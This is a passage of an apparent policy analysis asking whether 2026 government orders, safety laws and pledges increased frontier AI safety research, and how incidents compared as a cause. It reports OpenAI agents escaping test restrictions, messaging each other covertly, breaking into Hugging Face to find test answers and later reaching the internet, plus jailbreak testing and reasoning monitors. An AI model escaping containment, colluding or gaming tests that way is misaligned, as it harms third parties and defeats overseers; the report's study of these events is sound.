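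The government has disclosed too little to settle the matter. It did not publish the order or its reasons when it acted. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but he would not confirm or deny Jassy's role. He said that CAISI is responsible for the government's own assessments of frontier models, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means that a technology reaches users who are not supposed to have it. The phrase does not show how much the government relied on the new classifier and how much on Anthropic's promises.

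Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release before ordering the restrictions. If so, the company lost its product three days after launch despite having passed a review. A developer that cannot predict which flaws will lead to an order has less reason to fund research that would prevent such an order.

### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices made the request, citing security concerns. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

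OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6. On June 26, it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear these customers first, and quotes critics who saw the arrangement as an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no way to appeal. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process permanent but said that going along with it was the best way to reach a wider release soon.

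CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. A source in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light from the government. A White House official replied that companies need no permission, because a June executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing.

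OpenAI had strengthened this model's safeguards against misuse. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Sol, the most capable version, block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. A new classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses an answer that may be turning dangerous. OpenAI also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The most effective one it found succeeded in 10 percent of test tasks at first, and in none after OpenAI improved its defences.

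The government's request explains little of this work. Private testing firms began looking for jailbreaks on June 3, nine days before the order against Anthropic and about three weeks before the request to OpenAI. OpenAI announced the 700,000 hours on the day the restricted release began and gave the same figure on July 9, so its published numbers show no increase while access was limited. The restriction did bring more official testing, and OpenAI meanwhile continued its own tests with human experts.

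The computing time is also less impressive when converted to dollars. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, it would have cost about $1 million, slightly less than the $1.2 million OpenAI spent on lobbying that quarter. This estimate excludes salaries and outside testers, which may have cost much more.

The UK's AI Security Institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing the stronger safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. By contrast, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, although no tester had found a universal one.

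Officials may have had reasons to treat the two companies differently. GPT-5.6 appeared to be slightly less capable than Mythos 5, and the British testers could see details of the safeguards that real attackers could not. But a developer comparing the cases might reasonably conclude that early cooperation with officials matters more than the strength of its filters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, drew a lesson more encouraging to supporters of regulatory threats. The day after OpenAI announced the coming wide release, he told CNBC that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", according to Axios.

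OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6's alignment before releasing it. In programming tasks, the model was more likely than its predecessor to do things the user had not asked for, although this was still rare. OpenAI disclosed the problem and released the model anyway. Officials had asked for the restriction on security grounds, and nothing public suggests that they required OpenAI to fix this behaviour before a wider release.

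### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

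In April, the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on April 28, after about four weeks. OpenAI explained more clearly what data it used for training, and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. The Garante also wanted a proper age verification system, but gave OpenAI until the end of September to introduce one.

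Most of these changes required lawyers and web designers, not AI researchers. The complaint about false information was harder to resolve because nobody knew how to make a language model reliably accurate. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting such errors was technically impossible at the time, and instead let people request the deletion of false information about them. The Garante let the service return on that basis. As with Fable 5, the regulator accepted a more modest remedy for a problem the developer could not solve quickly.

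DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose not to comply and withdrew its app from the Italian market instead of making the kind of changes that had brought ChatGPT back. On January 28, 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from, what it used the data for and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient and, on January 30, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

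OpenAI probably had more to lose than DeepSeek by leaving Italy. It was selling subscriptions across Europe, where other privacy regulators were beginning to ask similar questions, so the changes it made for Italy could help it keep a much larger market. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, so leaving Italy cost it little direct revenue. Many developers could do without a smaller country's market, though few could give up the United States.

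DeepSeek had also published its main models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run a model. An Italian company could therefore still download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own machines after the app became unavailable.

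## Have safety laws and pledges increased the amount of safety research?

Laws and public pledges last for years, which gives developers time to hire researchers and start new projects, whereas a withdrawal order gives them only days or weeks to respond. Frontier developers now publish risk reports and let outside groups assess their models, but it is much less clear that laws or pledges have led them to do more research. No published study appears to isolate such an effect, and developers rarely release the figures needed to measure one.

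### How to measure research volume

The simplest measure of safety research is the number of people doing it. By informal counts, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, when another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical questions. The field has probably grown since then. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish fellowships that train AI safety researchers in 2026, although a fellowship does not guarantee a research job.

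These counts are rough because they rely on team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They can miss people at large companies who spend only part of their time on safety. The industry has also grown quickly. OpenAI's staff grew from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 a few years later, so the number of safety researchers could double while their share of the workforce fell.

Headcounts also become less informative as AI takes over research tasks. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. "Led" means that the models did most of a task while people supervised. A safety team could therefore produce much more research without hiring anyone.

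A second measure is computing power, which Anthropic considers one of the easiest to verify, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). In September 2026, the company released one of the few such figures from inside a frontier developer. Safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

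This figure isn't directly comparable to the 5 percent in Gan's baseline, which is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's computing power, safety work would have used only 3 percent of the total. But Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so a small share can support a lot of it.

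Safety's share of computing power can also change while the amount of safety research stays the same. If safety work uses 6 out of 100 units and a large training run doubles the other 94, safety's share falls to about 3 percent. A figure from a single week is especially sensitive to such changes.

Spending figures tend to make companies' safety efforts look better than they are, because budgets are growing so fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company growing at that rate could cut safety from 10 percent of its computing budget to 1 percent and still spend about nine times as much on it per year.

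It also matters what a company counts as safety research. OpenAI's new monitoring of its AI systems adds about 20 percent to the computing power they need, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring may prevent accidents, but running a monitor is different from studying how to build a better one. A company that reported both as "safety" could show a large increase without doing any new research.

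In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the type, user and hours of every job their computers run, and then classify each job. They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the computing power in question, the method might be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but it would be far too inaccurate to track safety research, because the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

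Published papers are the easiest output to count, but companies can keep important results private or split one project into several papers. Researchers also change the labels they use for their work. The number who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but some of them had probably already worked on similar questions under another name. A new law could similarly encourage researchers to relabel existing technical work as safety research.

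Nobody outside the companies can yet compare how much computing power they devoted to safety research before and after a law. Anthropic has published data for only one week, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published anything comparable.

### What the laws and pledges require

| Instrument | Legal force | Main requirements | Does it require research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents | No |
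| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | For the most capable models: test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft | Only if existing methods can't reduce a risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Write a safety framework, use outside evaluators and give risk management enough resources | Encourages it but sets no amount |
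| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release | No |
| White House Accord of September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | No, but companies must monitor alignment |

None of these instruments specifies how much research a company must do. By contrast, Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety research.

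The state laws mainly require disclosure. Anthropic, which supported them and a similar Illinois law, wanted developers to reveal their safety procedures and test results so that the public and scientists could see risks as they emerged. A company can comply by describing the research it already does, even if it does very little.

The European rules come closest to requiring research. They oblige developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect society as a whole. The code of practice includes loss of control among them. A developer that could not reduce such a risk with existing methods would have to invent new ones or hold the model back. The code also calls for companies to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money and computing power. However, companies first judge what is enough themselves, and a regulator would find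 it hard to prove them wrong about a problem nobody has solved.

The June executive order is more about cybersecurity than research. It asks companies to share models with the government before release and to help choose trusted partners who get early access, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). It also tells federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix software vulnerabilities. In August, the leading AI companies agreed to a framework for the pre-release reviews, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviews cover alignment.

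The Accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, does mention alignment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved.

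Monitoring alignment well would require research, since current tests can miss serious faults. But the Accord does not say how good the monitoring has to be, so a company could run the tests it already has. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

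In December, the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

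The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for internal teams could lead to new hiring, particularly at companies that have no such team. A company could also meet it by renaming an existing team or moving people from alignment research to monitoring.

### What changed after the rules

Much of what these instruments require was already common among the leading developers:

| Required practice | Earlier example |
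|---|---|
| A published safety framework (SB 53, RAISE and the EU code) | Anthropic's policy of 2023 and its rivals' versions |
| Government testing before release (June 2026 order) | CAISI had tested some unreleased models by May 2026 |
| Outside assessment (EU code and the Accord) | The evaluation group METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 |

The rules did not cause safety research that came before them, unless companies did it in anticipation. That is possible, because politicians had discussed AI laws since at least 2023, but it is hard to test.

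Under SB 53, California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, which companies were previously free to do. But the law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, which the law did nothing to prevent.

Anthropic's February risk report also appeared soon after SB 53 took effect, but Anthropic was rewriting its own safety policy at the same time, and no public evidence shows which of the two prompted the report. A risk report mostly describes research and testing that a company has done, so one more report does not necessarily mean more research.

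Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the European code, while Meta refused to when it came out in 2025. Faster growth in safety research at the three signatories would be some evidence that the code mattered. But the AI Act applies to Meta even though it didn't sign, and companies that were already doing more safety work may have been more willing to sign. Researchers would also need budget figures that these companies have not released.

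The June order and the August framework probably increased official testing. They came just before and after the two cases in which the government restricted models by Anthropic and OpenAI, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the restrictions. Neither document gives companies a reason to study alignment unless the government's tests cover it.

The Accord's first deadlines are at the end of December, so it is too early to judge it by its results. Outside assessment has expanded since September, but the Accord explains at most part of this. On September 17, twelve days before the signing, Anthropic announced its plan to place independent evaluators inside the company in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI's programme came after the signing. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November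 16, four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

The Accord may have influenced the timing or scope of OpenAI's programme. But OpenAI had also just had serious incidents over the summer, which gave it other reasons to want outside assessors. The Accord's clearest effect may eventually be at Nvidia or xAI, if the December deadline leads either company to set up its first safety team or hire its first auditor.

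The government has also taken on more work. At its first meeting in October, the task force behind the Accord commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). This work could produce better information for later rules, but it is not research by developers.

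### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Accord is the latest in a series of voluntary agreements, and researchers have studied the first one in detail. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight commitments on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Each company got a point for every question that its own documents, made public by the end of 2024, answered satisfactorily.

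The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent, although Apple had only had about five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the Accord.

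These scores depend on what companies disclosed as much as on what they did, so a low score can mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. The companies had promised to publish information about only some of their commitments, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it.

The scores are also a poor measure of how much safety research companies do. "Advance AI safety research" is one of the 30 questions, so a company could do none and still score 97 percent. Because each answer is yes or no, a small programme scores the same as a large one. Wang and colleagues note that public information does not show whether the promises changed what companies did. They recommend that future agreements use precise wording, fit the commitments to each kind of company, and require reports that outsiders can verify.

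The Accord follows little of this advice. Its terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI, and companies decide for themselves what counts as adequate monitoring. The December deadlines specify more precisely when companies should act, but none is for publishing audit results.

A second set of promises came from an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that they agreed to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

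The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back dangerous models, but neither promise required a specific amount of research. The promise to publish probably had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released their first frameworks in February 2025, just before the deadline at the follow-up summit in Paris. The promise to hold back dangerous models is much harder to assess because it applies only once a company decides that its own model is too risky. A company that has never held back a model may have kept its promise, or it may have set its standard of danger too high.

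### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give its Superalignment team, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and the team's was far below the promised level. When the team asked for extra chips between budget meetings, managers routinely refused. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 after both its leaders resigned.

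One of the leaders, Jan Leike, confirmed publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team had received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, according to a short summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

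The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI could dispute what it had promised. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained to the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI said it had committed the computing power to AI safety in general, not to Superalignment. On that reading, work on misuse safeguards or testing could count towards the pledge, which most people had understood to be about alignment.

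Even a generous version of the pledge would have become less significant over time, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, reserved 20 for alignment, and tripled its total every year. By 2026 it would have 2,700 units, with only 0.7 percent reserved for alignment. A lawmaker who wanted to guarantee a certain amount of research would need to specify which year's computing power the percentage applies to.

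OpenAI also changed the direction of its safety work. After Leike resigned, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical methods for future ones. Testing could involve as many people and chips, but it leaves out much of what the Superalignment team was supposed to do.

The case is good evidence that a voluntary promise of research can fail even when it includes a number, but we can learn little from it about what a binding rule would achieve. The public found out that the promise had failed only because employees left and talked to journalists.

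### Does disclosure produce research or paperwork?

Critics worry that disclosure rules make safety researchers spend time writing reports instead of doing research. The people who best understand a model's risks are often the ones who would otherwise be studying them. Suppose a company releases six models a year, and ten safety researchers spend a month on the documents for each. The documents would take five researcher-years, which is 1% of the yearly research time at a company with 500 safety researchers, but a fifth for a team of 25, the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

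Anthropic worried that AI laws written in 2023 or 2024, before anyone knew what form the risks would take, might create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important dangers. It therefore supported disclosure laws, which require companies to describe what they do without dictating how they do it. Lawmakers could later use that evidence to write more precise rules.

Disclosure has allowed outsiders to find weak arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of it automating research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. Readers of that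 review could ask for better tests, which someone would have to develop. A published report could plausibly lead to new research in this way, although METR's review does not show that this happened.

There is less evidence for the other half of the argument, that disclosure leads to stronger laws. Anthropic now considers disclosure insufficient and has proposed binding rules. But its main example of why they are needed now is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities, rather than anything a state law forced a company to reveal. The Accord mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing so.

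The objection that paperwork takes time away from safety research is also mostly theoretical so far. Companies have not published how many hours they spend on compliance, and the largest ones can afford to hire people for it. Smaller developers have more reason to worry, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Disclosure laws could do more for safety research if they required companies to report how much of it they do. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, so a rule requiring it to publish the Superalignment team's share could have exposed the shortfall within months, while the team still existed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require such a figure, so a company can comply with both while its alignment research shrinks. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor measures like the 6 percent share. If Anthropic and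 its rivals publish that figure regularly, researchers will at least be able to see whether it changes when a new law takes effect.

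## What else pushed developers toward safety work in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and put more people on safety. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, and more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for a way to slow AI down. These events may explain the extra safety work better than anything a government did, though a supporter of regulatory threats could point out that the changes began within weeks of the June order against Anthropic.

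### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, left messages for one another on an internal system, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds took part in the attack.

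Better security could have stopped the agents, but their behaviour was also a failure of alignment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task. Some noticed that they were attacking a real company and carried on, while others refused to take part.

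OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One internal team saw some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not realise what these meant.

On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and it disclosed its role the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described this as the company's second such announcement in two days. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A different model, used only for internal research, was mainly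 responsible for the attack, and OpenAI has since quarantined it.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI said its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again.

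### What employees asked for

In July, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to work with other countries on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to control the speed of automated AI development.

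By July 28, the statement had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their managers. The signatories' request depends on the government, and they did not ask their employers to do more alignment research.

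Employees can put more direct pressure on a company by leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety or ethics who had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

Competition for recruits may also push developers toward safety work. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose the company because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, which he says almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this method in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, leading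 rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

Employees' influence has limits. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. A developer that will lose some safety researchers before it changes course is also responding to pressures from outside its staff.

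### Amodei's two essays

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

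Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study the problem directly. He believed an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay did not visibly slow Anthropic at first. In early November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). However, a comparison with the previous year could miss a slowdown that began in September.

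Amodei announced more concrete steps on November 30. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

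Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company had already moved dozens in recent months. An informal count found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, so 100 would be a sixth of the field. The 100 are split among four kinds of work, so the number who moved to alignment research could be much smaller. Even so, this is the clearest public case in 2026 of a developer moving people from capabilities research to safety.

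The six-week delay itself may change little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AI Futures Project estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay and can use the results once pretraining begins. Amodei says this research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps doing it, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

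The six weeks still give Anthropic time to improve its security before this model exists. How much they help alignment depends mostly on what the reassigned employees achieve.

### One timeline

| Date in 2026 | Governments | Incidents, employees and companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 12–30 | A US order takes two Anthropic models off the market | |
| July 10–20 | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI discovers it |
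| July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late July | | OpenAI begins a two-week training pause |
| August 10 | Lawmakers are working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill | |
| August 14–18 | | Anthropic argues that it need not pause, and OpenAI announces its pause |
| Mid-September | | Amodei publishes his first essay |
| September 20–26 | President Trump rules out "putting on brakes" | Another OpenAI agent gets online, and OpenAI pauses again |
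| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | |
| November 19 | | Anthropic sells shares to the public |
| November 30 | | Amodei announces the training delay |
| December | The Accord's signatories agree on deadlines | |

Fear of regulation and reaction to incidents should leave different patterns:

| | If fear of regulation was the main cause | If incidents were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
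| Timing | Safety work grows after an order or a serious bill | Safety work grows soon after an accident |
| Problems studied | Whatever officials are asking about | Whatever went wrong |
| Differences between companies | Companies under the same rules respond alike, or the one that officials have punished responds most | The company with the worst accident responds most |
| When officials become less threatening | Safety work slows | Safety work continues |

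### What the record supports

OpenAI's behaviour fits the incident explanation better. The company showed no obvious sign of giving safety a higher priority in the weeks after the June order. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 11 that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The reorganisation is weak evidence, because a merger can help safety researchers influence how a company trains its models. But the pause, a much bigger sacrifice, came within days of OpenAI discovering the attack.

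OpenAI's choice of problems is stronger evidence. It traced the agents' behaviour partly to cheating for higher scores, persisting with impossible tasks, and trusting instructions from other agents. It then expanded training that rewards a model for stopping safely when a task is broken, and began building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. In June, officials had asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, so a company that mainly wanted to satisfy them would have worked on its filters.

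OpenAI also had a reason to pause that came from its own safety framework, not from an accident or a new government demand. The framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. On August 7, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). California could have fined OpenAI for ignoring the framework, but the $1 million maximum is small compared with the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack, which experts told Fortune was probably $4 million to $15 million.

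The two companies' responses in August also favour the incident explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic faced the same federal reviews and the same bills, but only Anthropic had lost a product to a government order. If fear of regulation had been decisive, Anthropic should have been the more cautious of the two. Instead it argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, but those incidents were less severe. Anthropic may also have had less to catch up on, because it had moved engineers to security and related work that spring.

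*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not slow AI down. OpenAI paused training for the second time that week. However, Condon also describes pressure from members of Congress, who could act without the president's encouragement, so the threat of government action remained.

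Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. No public order required it, and the Accord does not call for delays. Amodei says no incident prompted it either, but in his September essay he gives OpenAI's incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The attack could have convinced him that developers needed a higher standard of safety without causing this decision. His other reason, the speed of AI progress, would have applied even if OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test.

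Regulation may have influenced the timing of Anthropic's training delay. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Pretraining is now due to start in January, when the new Congress takes office. This could easily be a coincidence, since Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along.

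Governments and accidents seem to have influenced different kinds of safety work. The June order led Anthropic to improve a misuse safeguard. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to work on containment, monitoring and alignment, which no government had required. This reading is plausible but not firmly established, because the evidence covers only two companies and one summer.

### Customers, insurers and investors

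Customers probably had less influence on alignment than accidents did. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart after the company refused Pentagon demands. This suggests that some people reward a company for taking a stand, but the dispute was not about alignment research. Business customers can also discourage safety work. Rojas notes that many of them plan around predictable release dates, which safety delays disrupt.

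No public evidence suggests that insurers prompted any of these changes. Insurers can do little to check a developer's safeguards or cover its largest losses. An insurer could still have raised questions in private negotiations, but would have had much less influence than a failed test that forced OpenAI to rebuild its research systems.

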